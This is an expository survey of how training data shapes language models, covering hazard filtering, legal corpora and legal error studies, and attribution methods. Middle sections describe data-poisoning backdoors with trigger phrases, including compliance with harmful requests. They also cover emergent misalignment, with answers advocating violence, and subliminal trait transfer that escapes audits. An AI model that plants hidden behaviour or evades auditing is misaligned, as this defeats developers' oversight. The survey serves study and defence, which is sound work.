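In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to hazardous biology from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter language models. The resulting models scored much lower on questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The effect withstood more than ten times as much further training on the subject as earlier safeguards added after pretraining. The models could still use hazardous information given in a prompt, so the researchers recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

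Filtering has had similar effects in protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, left viral proteins out of the training data. The models did worse on viral proteins but about as well on most others, and the difference grew with model size. Further training could restore the lost performance with modest computation, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the same is true of the filtered language models. Knowing that a corpus lacks hazardous data therefore helps predict what the released model can do, but not what it could do after someone else trains it further.

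## Legal corpora: adapted models and the pattern of legal errors

Courts and legislatures publish much of what they write, so legal text is easier to collect than patient records. Developers have used legal text to adapt general models, as they have done with medical text. Researchers can also check a model's answers on a large scale against public court records, which show who wrote each opinion, which court issued it and which earlier cases it cites.

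### The Pile of Law

Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), in *Pile of Law*, presented a corpus of about 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text in English. It has roughly 30 billion words from 35 sources:

| Content | Gigabytes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US court opinions | 79.1 | 30.9% |
| Briefs and other documents filed in US courts | 71.5 | 27.9% |
| Two collections of contracts | 56.0 | 21.9% |
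| Decisions on US veterans' benefits | 17.6 | 6.9% |
| US state codes | 9.0 | 3.5% |
| Hearings of the US Congress | 8.2 | 3.2% |
| Everything else, including bills, regulations and federal statutes | 14.6 | 5.7% |

The corpus is overwhelmingly American. Sources from other countries and international bodies make up about 2.8 gigabytes, or 1%, while a single US agency's decisions on veterans' benefits take up more than six times as much. British and Irish judgments are missing because BAILII, the website that publishes them, forbids storing copies. Most of the court filings date from 2018 or later because the source limited how fast the team could download them.

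In law, too, a source's share of the corpus can understate how much of its text appears there. The US Code, which contains the general federal statutes, makes up only 0.14% of the corpus, but opinions and briefs often quote statutes. The 140-billion-token corpus for the Chinese model in *PoliLegalLM* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar imbalance, with 50 billion tokens of court judgments and 2 billion of statutes and judicial interpretations.

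### Filtering rules taken from the law

Developers usually decide for themselves which private or offensive text to remove from a corpus. Henderson and colleagues suggest starting from rules that courts and agencies have already developed. Nearly all the legal systems they examined protect the identity of minors, and none normally publishes birth dates, identity numbers or account numbers. Developers could therefore remove these details from any corpus. The systems differ on adults' names, which US courts usually publish and German courts leave out. Henderson and colleagues propose the US rules as a minimum.

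Some privacy rules depend on context, and a model can learn them from examples. US immigration decisions name some applicants and use only initials for others. Researchers trained a classifier to predict from the surrounding paragraph whether a decision used a name or initials, and it reached an F1 of about 80%. When they tested it on unrelated biographies, adding a sentence about asylum or torture made it more likely to predict initials, and adding one about a criminal offence made it less likely. Both results are consistent with federal regulations.

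Under legal norms on offensive language, judges may quote a racist statement but may not make one. Existing filters did not reflect this distinction. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the Supreme Court quoted a law against interracial marriage in order to strike it down. Four filters gave that quotation toxicity scores from 0.52 to 0.94, and each gave a lower score, from 0.26 to 0.54, to the passage in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) that denied citizenship to the descendants of enslaved Africans. A filter that discards whole documents could therefore delete *Loving* and keep *Dred Scott*. Henderson and colleagues did not test how filtering by legal norms would change a language model's behaviour.

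### Early legal models

Research on whether training on legal text improves models began with encoders. In 2021, Zheng and colleagues introduced CaseHOLD, a set of more than 53,000 multiple-choice questions that ask for the holding of a cited case, the legal rule it established. They found that pretraining on legal text helped mainly with tasks that closely resembled that text. Henderson and colleagues later trained a larger encoder on the much broader Pile of Law, and it did only about as well as smaller, more specialised ones.

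Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) worked on a far larger scale in *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*. They continued pretraining two general Mixtral models, with 54 and 141 billion parameters, on legal text. They list about 520 billion tokens, including 400 billion from legal web pages, 50 billion from an existing multinational legal corpus and 15 billion from US court opinions in the Pile. To preserve the models' other abilities, they also included general text (about 2% of the training mix) and mathematics (5%).

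After finetuning, both SaulLM models beat GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the Mixtral models of the same size on LegalBench-Instruct, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. These comparisons measure the combined effect of legal pretraining, legal finetuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers. The larger SaulLM also did better than the smaller one on at least three-quarters of the tasks in every category.

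As with the medical models, much of the added text was probably not new to Mixtral. Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that it had likely already seen most of their data, which came from public sources. They also thought applying their method to the newer Llama 3 might produce a better model than their largest one, even though Llama 3 had half as many parameters.

### Further training on US court opinions

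Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, isolated the effect of legal text more cleanly. They trained ModernBERT further on 8.3 million US court opinions, about 13 billion words. They also trained models of the same design from scratch on the same opinions, with a legal vocabulary. The results for the smaller of two model sizes, averaged over five runs, were:

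| Test | ModernBERT | Trained further | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting Supreme Court opinions by subject (F1) | 65.3 | 67.5 | 63.4 |
| CaseHOLD | 74.8 | 76.1 | 74.9 |
| Finding the passage that a court goes on to cite | 70.6 | 71.5 | 72.2 |
| Finding the passage needed for a bar exam question | 2.6 | 5.3 | 6.5 |

The last two rows show how often the right passage was among the first ten results. Further training improved all four scores, mostly by one to three points. In the larger model, further training gave the best result on every test, although the gain in sorting opinions was within the margin of error.

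Training from scratch helped the smaller model only with search, where exact legal vocabulary probably matters more. ModernBERT had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the court opinions alone provided far less text. Its general vocabulary was also less of a handicap than medical researchers had expected a general vocabulary to be in their field, since it split opinions into only 1.9% more tokens than the legal vocabulary did.

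Stammbach and Henderson tested the models on filling in missing words and found that further training improved the answers on US legal terms and crimes but worsened them on terms from the European Court of Human Rights. The 2021 finding that legal training helps most on tasks similar to the training corpus therefore still applies to this newer encoder.

### Separating legal data from the age of the base model

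Newer base models bring improvements unrelated to legal data, such as the ability to read longer documents. Using ModernBERT's full input length instead of 512 tokens raised the smaller model's score for sorting Supreme Court opinions by 8.5 points. At full length, training on the legal corpus added only 2.2 points. On CaseHOLD, however, the best result from an earlier generation of encoders, which included legal ones, was 75.4, slightly above ModernBERT's 74.8.

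The differences are much larger among models that generate text. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on 3,462 real Chinese cases, with tasks such as predicting criminal charges and identifying the relevant law. Two earlier legal models, WisdomInterrogatory and DISC-LawLLM-7B, averaged 0.373 and 0.448. Qwen3-8B, a general model from 2025 with no added legal training, scored 0.641. The older legal models started from weaker base models, so their lower scores do not mean that legal training was useless.

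Hu and colleagues also gave the same legal training to two base models of similar size, which allows a better comparison:

| Base model | Before legal training | After legal training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 0.337 | 0.645 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 0.641 | 0.779 | 0.138 |
| Advantage of Qwen3 | 0.303 | 0.133 | |

Choosing the newer model helped about as much as giving the older one legal training. Legal training added less than half as much to the newer, stronger model, so the two gains partly overlapped. After legal training, Qwen3-8B scored higher than the best large general model in the comparison, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 0.747.

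But these base models differ in more than age. Qwen3 comes from a Chinese developer and was probably trained on much more Chinese text. The legal training also used finetuning and reinforcement learning rather than continued pretraining. Its 2.73 million examples were built from Chinese court documents, so part of the gain may come from practice on similar tasks.

In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) midtrained existing models on about 100 billion tokens, 60% of them legal. They limited the legal documents to those from the previous five years and favoured provisions still in force. They did not have the base models' original training data to mix in, so they substituted text that a base model already predicted well. LegalOne outperformed much larger general models on Chinese legal tasks, but it also underwent finetuning and reinforcement learning, so these comparisons do not show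 how much midtraining contributed.

How valuable legal training looks can depend on how answers are scored. In *LEGALMIDM*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) compared an 11.5-billion-parameter Korean legal model with larger general ones. On five writing and question-answering tasks, the legal model averaged 41.1 for overlap with reference answers, against 30.6 for the best general model. But when GPT-4o graded the answers, the averages were 7.87 and 7.80. Much of the apparent advantage may therefore be in wording and format. The legal model had a clearer lead on multiple-choice questions (65% against 45%). They also found that mixing general text into both continued pretraining and finetuning gave better legal results than using legal text alone.

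### Large Legal Fictions

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the law general models get wrong. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They designed 14 tasks, from naming the author of an opinion to stating its central holding, and put more than 800,000 questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2.

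The study checked the answers for nine tasks against legal databases. The other five tasks had no simple answer key, so the study asked each question twice, with some randomness in the model's output, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers contradicted each other, which would mean at least one was wrong. This method misses errors that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

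On the questions with an answer key, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. All four models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases when Dahl and colleagues pooled these tasks. GPT-4's results on individual tasks were less regular:

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
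| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Name a case that it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| What is its central holding? (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

The first row exaggerates the difference in knowledge. Each question included the case's citation, which reveals the level of the court. There is only one Supreme Court, but there are 13 courts of appeals and 94 district courts to choose from.

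The error rates also understate how much the models didn't know, because declining to answer counted as no error. Dahl and colleagues report that this was rare overall, but it probably lowered the error rates on some tasks. When asked for a quotation with no example answers in the prompt, GPT-4 had an error rate of 31% for Supreme Court cases and only 0.1% for both lower court levels. It is unlikely to have memorized obscure opinions better than famous ones, so it probably declined most of the lower-court requests. With examples in the prompt, its error rates for the lower levels rose to 64% and 74%.

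Comparing courts at the same level avoids some of these problems. Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and also did well on the First, Second and Third Circuits in the Northeast. They tended to do worse on circuits in the middle of the country, but they made the most errors on the D.C. Circuit, despite its reputation as the most influential.

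The models made fewer errors on prominent Supreme Court cases than on less prominent ones. Dahl and colleagues measured prominence with PageRank, which gives a case a high score when many other cases cite it, especially if those cases are prominent too. For all the models except Llama 2, errors dropped sharply above about the 90th percentile of prominence. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest cases and least common for those from 1953 to 1969.

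### Whether uneven coverage explains the errors

We would expect these patterns if models learn legal facts better when they appear more often, as they do with general knowledge. Later opinions, textbooks and news articles repeat the main facts of a leading Supreme Court case, while a district court ruling may appear in the corpus only once. Very recent cases have had little time to be discussed. The wrong answers also look like guesses from familiar names. When asked who wrote an opinion, the models named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, who wrote the well-known *Amistad* opinion.

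But Dahl and colleagues could not count how often each case appeared in the training data, because the models' corpora were closed. They measured prominence among courts instead, which only approximates frequency in a corpus. Prominent cases may also be easier for other reasons, such as having a clearer holding. The D.C. Circuit result shows that a court's reputation does not reliably predict accuracy, but without the corpora nobody can tell whether that court's cases were rare in the training data or difficult for another reason.

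A stronger test would apply the counting and retraining methods of Kandpal et al. and Nadkarni et al. to court cases, using a model whose training corpus is public. Comparing equally prominent cases that appear in different numbers of documents would help separate the effect of frequency from that of prominence.

### Later tests on newer models

Newer models invent fewer citations, but progress has not been steady. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations were false for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model from 2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 from late 2025. A citation counted as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference, so these rates exclude real cases cited for the wrong point.

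These rates are not comparable with those in *Large Legal Fictions*, because here the models chose which cases to cite. GPT-3.5 mostly chose landmark cases, with a median of over 500 later citations. The GPT-4o models made far fewer errors, even though the median for one of them was only 105. Liu and colleagues do not report whether each model made more errors on obscure cases than on prominent ones.

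Accuracy still varied by place in models from late 2024. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 everyday legal problems, each set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers compared the models' summaries with the laws they cited and found that error rates differed significantly between the cities. Uneven training data could explain this, but so could differences in how the laws are structured, and the study did not examine the models' corpora.

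Error rates also vary by type of legal source. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of references to laws. Frequency in the training data could explain this, since many judgments and textbooks repeat the same statutes, while most individual precedents are rarely mentioned. But some of the prompts seem to have included legal provisions, which would also reduce errors about laws.

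None of these studies repeats the comparison by court level, circuit and prominence on newer models. They show that legal errors remain uneven, but not whether the pattern Dahl and colleagues found still holds.

Many legal research tools now search a database before answering, which should make them less dependent on what the model learned in training. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test in which such tools gave false information on 17% to 33% of questions. The search can return the wrong case, or the model can misinterpret the right one, so even a training corpus that covered every court equally would not prevent all of these errors.

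## Small datasets with large effects: planted text, narrow finetuning and hidden signals

In some experiments, a few hundred documents or a few thousand finetuning examples changed a model's behaviour far out of proportion to their share of the training data. In one case, the examples were lists of numbers with no visible connection to what the model learned from them. By contrast, billions of tokens of biomedical papers changed some general models very little.

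### Planted text in pretraining

Anyone who can publish a web page can place text where developers may later collect it. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens in the Pile with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors. The public benchmarks routinely used to test medical models would not have revealed the problem, because these models scored as well on them as models trained on the clean text.

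Alber and colleagues also checked the models' output against knowledge graphs, which are databases of established biomedical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 of 85.7%. Together these figures imply that about one in five flagged items was harmless.

A model learns about a drug mainly from text about that drug, so the effect of false claims should depend more on their share of that text than on their share of the whole corpus. A million false tokens make up only 0.001% of a 100-billion-token corpus, but they could be most of its text about a rare disease.

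Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger corpora weaken the effect of planted text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents. They ran each combination with three random seeds. Models of every size acquired the planted behaviour from 250 documents, which made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Planting 100 documents did not produce the behaviour.

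The behaviour was simple. The model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise wrote normally. In a second experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on number when they finetuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. These experiments don't show that 250 documents could plant something more complicated, such as a consistent bias across many subjects.

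The formula for corpora as mixtures of sources helps explain why the planted documents' share of the corpus matters so little. If a trigger occurs only in planted documents, those documents receive all the weight in that context, whether they are a hundredth of the corpus or a millionth. The model still needs enough examples to learn the connection, but one simple rule takes up little capacity. The invented biographies that small models failed to learn needed much more, because every person came with a new set of unrelated facts.

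### Narrow finetuning and emergent misalignment

A small finetuning set can also change behaviour on subjects it doesn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cite answers that suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity.

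The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. In the most informative control, which Nadaf also describes, Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the effect. The two datasets differed in what they implied about the intentions of whoever wrote the answers.

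In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Finetuning on either kind of wrong answer produced broad misalignment, slightly more for the subtle errors, while finetuning on correct answers did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, even though the model received only a score, with no harmful text to imitate.

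The leading explanation is that the data strengthen a general persona. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Strengthening its representation of a malicious speaker makes bad car advice more probable, but also changes its answers about money or politics. An ideal model similarly uses context to infer a text's source, but finetuning makes the change permanent.

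Wang and colleagues tested the explanation with a sparse autoencoder that divided GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. One feature, which they called "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the finetuned models made such answers less frequent.

Nadaf identified a group of persona-related directions in the activity of a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful finetuning. Blocking them throughout finetuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4%. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the finetuning data, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of the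 persona from the effect of learning that behaviour.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of such features. The documents came from an open corpus, which stood in for the models' undisclosed training data. The features responded to stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Finetuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but finetuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing must therefore contribute to the effect. A filter for villainous text, like the filter for text about AI that Tice and colleagues tested, could remove many documents that do little harm by themselves.

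### When emergent misalignment does not appear

Later experiments have found emergent misalignment to be less regular than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases, stopping the finetuning early avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. However, when Vetter and colleagues finetuned four smaller models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, all four became misaligned, at rates from 17% to 35%.

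The original control does not always work either. When Nadaf finetuned the 14-billion-parameter model on Betley and colleagues' data, the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5–8.0% of the time. The difference was small, but it was the opposite of what the persona explanation predicts.

The speed of recovery is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), realignment at first seemed almost as easy, but a difference in response length explained much of it. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

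Domingues and colleagues addressed some of these problems with a larger test of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They finetuned eight models on 13 datasets and left out questions on the subject of the finetuning data. For example, a model trained on insecure code was not scored on writing malware. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. The effect is therefore real, but models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

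The effects of finetuning depend on the starting model as well as the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied between questions and that a model's internal activity before finetuning partly predicted where it would appear.

### Correct facts that the model does not know

Finetuning data can do harm even when every answer is true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested a common suspicion that training a model to state facts it has not learned teaches it to make things up. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each factual question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They classed the 36% of facts that the model never got right as unknown, and divided the rest into three groups by how reliably the model answered correctly.

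They then finetuned the model on different groups and tested it on other questions. In the table, "early" means stopping when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. "Late" means stopping after 50 passes, by which point the model had learned every example.

| Facts used for finetuning | All questions, early | All questions, late | Questions the model reliably knew, early | Questions the model reliably knew, late |
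|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model failed on almost half the questions it had previously answered reliably. Early stopping avoided most of the damage because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones.

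To rule out fixed-budget substitution as the cause, Gekhman and colleagues also deleted the unknown facts from mixed datasets without replacing them. With early stopping this made almost no difference, but after long training the smaller dataset gave better results, so learning the unknown facts did do harm. Their results fit a simple formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the shares of the finetuning examples that are known and unknown facts, respectively, and that the model has learned so far. If half of the examples are unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the predicted accuracy is 40.6%. Once it has learned the other half too, accuracy falls to 36.4%.

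*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two later findings that may explain the harm. After finetuning, models tend to answer unfamiliar questions the way such questions were answered in the training data. Names a model has just learned as answers also become more probable in contexts where they are irrelevant. For example, a model that learns a new fact about one town might then name that town when asked about others.

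### Traits passed on through number sequences

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data that show no readable sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The researchers told one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and finetuned a second copy, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then named owls more often. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects with code and written reasoning, and also transferred misaligned behaviour this way.

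The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student had started from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain why, and Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, sets out the underlying calculation. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ, and let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training penalises the squared difference, the student's first update is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its component in the teacher's direction is proportional to

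Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The first update therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the data is about, though it may not move the student closer either. The argument fails if the two models start from different parameters, because their outputs then differ for many other reasons. Even when the models start from the same parameters, the calculation does not show how far the student will move or whether the trait will appear in its answers. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, but the teacher with the owl preference differed only in its instructions.

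### Three accounts of the mechanism

Blank and colleagues use steering vectors to explain how a teacher model instructed to love an animal passes that preference to a student. A steering vector is a fixed quantity added to a model's internal activity that pushes its output in one direction. They found that the instruction acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one because it helps to predict the teacher's numbers. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the data, almost none of the preference passed to the student. The vector also predicted which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. If adding it directly did not change a model's stated preference, neither did training on the numbers. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why transfer between them usually fails.

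Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, emphasise accidental connections inside the model. A preference for owls may slightly change which numbers a teacher model writes, even though owls and those numbers have no meaningful link, and a student model can learn the preference from the numbers only if it has the same accidental connections. When they added random noise to the parameters that teacher and student shared, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. The noise should have weakened a meaningful link between owls and particular numbers.

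They did not find a steering vector in students of instructed teachers, which seems to contradict the first account. However, they looked for a vector derived from requests for information about the animal, while Blank and colleagues used the change that the teacher's instruction produced, so the two groups may have been looking for different things.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common finetuning shortcut that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. The capacity of that addition depends on a number called the rank. Before finetuning, one model named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 20.8% of the time at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. With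 full finetuning, which changes all the parameters, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the standard instruction that preceded every training example. When the test omitted that instruction, the rate at rank 32 fell to 12.9%.

Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, so the evidence on this point is fairly consistent. Other results vary with the setup. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe reached almost 100% preference for some animals with a model from the same family.

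A shared origin isn't strictly necessary either. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, cite transfer between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. They also selected existing human-preference examples that agreed with a hidden trait, and these affected unrelated models too.

### Attempts to detect hidden traits

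Cloud and colleagues could not identify the trait by having other language models examine the data. Hu and colleagues had more success with SALVE, which searches for the instruction that makes the original model best at predicting the suspicious data. That model generated the data when given the teacher's instruction, so the teacher's instruction should give the lowest average loss.

SALVE produced an instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs (five for each of four animals), while seven standard search methods never did. It also worked on some datasets that had not changed a student model, so a trait can be present in the data without being passed on.

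In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) finetune a model separately on several datasets that the same teacher model produced for different tasks. They then look for the parameter change shared by all the finetuned models, since a hidden trait should vary less across datasets than task skills do. Removing this change suppressed the animal preferences with almost no loss of task performance. Amplifying it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a researcher could discover the trait without suspecting it beforehand. However, the method always finds some shared change, even when there is no hidden trait. So far, it has worked on one 7-billion-parameter model, with animal preferences as the hidden trait.

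Detection before training is harder. Madl found a measure that predicted transfer almost perfectly in small digit-recognition networks, but none that worked reliably for language models. Filtering out a forbidden word did not stop the transfer. When students learned to match a teacher that favoured a particular name, but training ignored that name, its probability still rose about 2,500-fold, to an average of 0.40, because related words carried the preference. A tendency to agree with users also passed to students, and none of Madl's four audits detected it.

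Testing the finished model is also difficult because developers often compress models by storing their parameters less precisely, which can change a hidden preference. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) gave a model a hidden preference for pandas, which it named about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for controls. One 4-bit compression method raised the rate to about 64%, and another lowered it to about 29%. A preference of similar strength learned from open statements about pandas hardly changed.

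### Consequences for reading a corpus

A random sample will usually miss rare content. If the documents in a 260-billion-token corpus average 1,000 tokens, there are about 260 million of them, and an auditor who read 100,000 at random would have only a 9% chance of seeing any of 250 planted documents. Infini-gram would help only if the auditor knew which phrase to look for. Planted medical claims may also look like ordinary medical text, so finding them requires checking whether they are true.

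A topic label such as "code" or "health" is not enough to identify data whose effects extend beyond its topic. A topic classifier could put insecure code and the same code from a security course in one category, although they had very different effects on GPT-4o. An auditor would also need to record whether the answers are correct and what they imply about the writer's intentions. Those records still would not identify the facts that Gekhman and colleagues found harmful, because the facts were true and unfamiliar only to a particular base model. Finding them requires testing that model as well as reading the data.

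When a trait leaves no readable sign in the text, the most useful information developers can record may be which model generated the text and what parameters that model started from. For example, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote many of Olmo 3's finetuning answers but do not share its starting parameters. This makes the original form of subliminal learning less likely but does not rule out the broader transfer between models.

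## Tracing an output back to training documents

When a model gives a wrong date or harmful advice, its developers may want to know which training documents were responsible. Text matching finds documents that contain the same words as the output. Influence functions estimate which documents made the model more likely to produce the output. The two methods often identify different documents, because a document can state a fact without affecting the model much, or affect an answer without stating it.

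### Matching text with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, highlights the parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, including the finetuning data:

1. Starting from each token of the answer, it finds the longest passage that also occurs in the training data. This takes one search of Infini-gram's sorted list, because the best partial match is always next to the place where the full text would be.
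2. It drops passages that run past the end of a sentence and keeps those least likely to occur by chance, judged by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining passage and ranks them with BM25, the keyword method, by their similarity to the prompt and answer.

Tracing took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. In one example, the model correctly solved a problem from a US mathematics competition, and a line of its calculation appeared verbatim in the data used after pretraining.

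Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. The model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of other documents, or composed it itself. Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace could find the source of 7-token pieces of code with renamed variables, but did poorly above 15 tokens because each renamed variable breaks the match.

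Matches can also be concentrated in one part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the method to OLMo 2's answers to moral questions and found 86% of the matched tokens in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its decision. But a decision is probably much shorter than the reasoning before it, so these shares do not measure how strongly training text influenced either.

### The influence formula

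To estimate how removing a document z would affect a query q (a prompt with its answer), researchers calculate

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(q) is the query's gradient, a list of how fast the loss on the answer changes as each parameter increases.
- ∇L(z) is the document's gradient, the same list for the loss on the document.
- H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which describes how sharply the average training loss bends as the parameters change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

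Each document pulls the parameters towards values that lower its own loss. Removing the document moves them the other way, but not far in directions where the average loss rises steeply. With n documents, removing z shifts the parameters by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the loss on the answer. A positive influence therefore means the answer would be less likely without the document.

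### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model fits a straight line, y = a + bx, to 400 points, made up of 100 copies each of (−2, 0), (−2, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 6). Its loss on each point is half the squared error. The best line passes midway between the two distinct points at each value of x, so a = 3 and b = 1.

Take (2, 6) as the query. The line predicts 5, an error of −1. The gradient is the error for a and the error times x for b, or (−1, −2). The curvature is 1 for a and 4 for b, the average of x². There is no interaction between the parameters because the x values average zero. The inverse therefore leaves the product for a unchanged and divides the product for b by 4. For a training copy of (2, 6), the influence is

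(−1)(−1)/1 + (−2)(−2)/4 = 1 + 1 = 2

Dividing by 400 gives the expected rise in the query's loss after removing one copy, 0.005. The model is small enough to check this by fitting the line again:

| Training point | Gradient | Product without curvature | Influence | Estimated change in loss | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | (−1, −2) | 5 | 2 | +0.00500 | +0.00504 |
| (2, 4) | (1, 2) | −5 | −2 | −0.00500 | −0.00501 |
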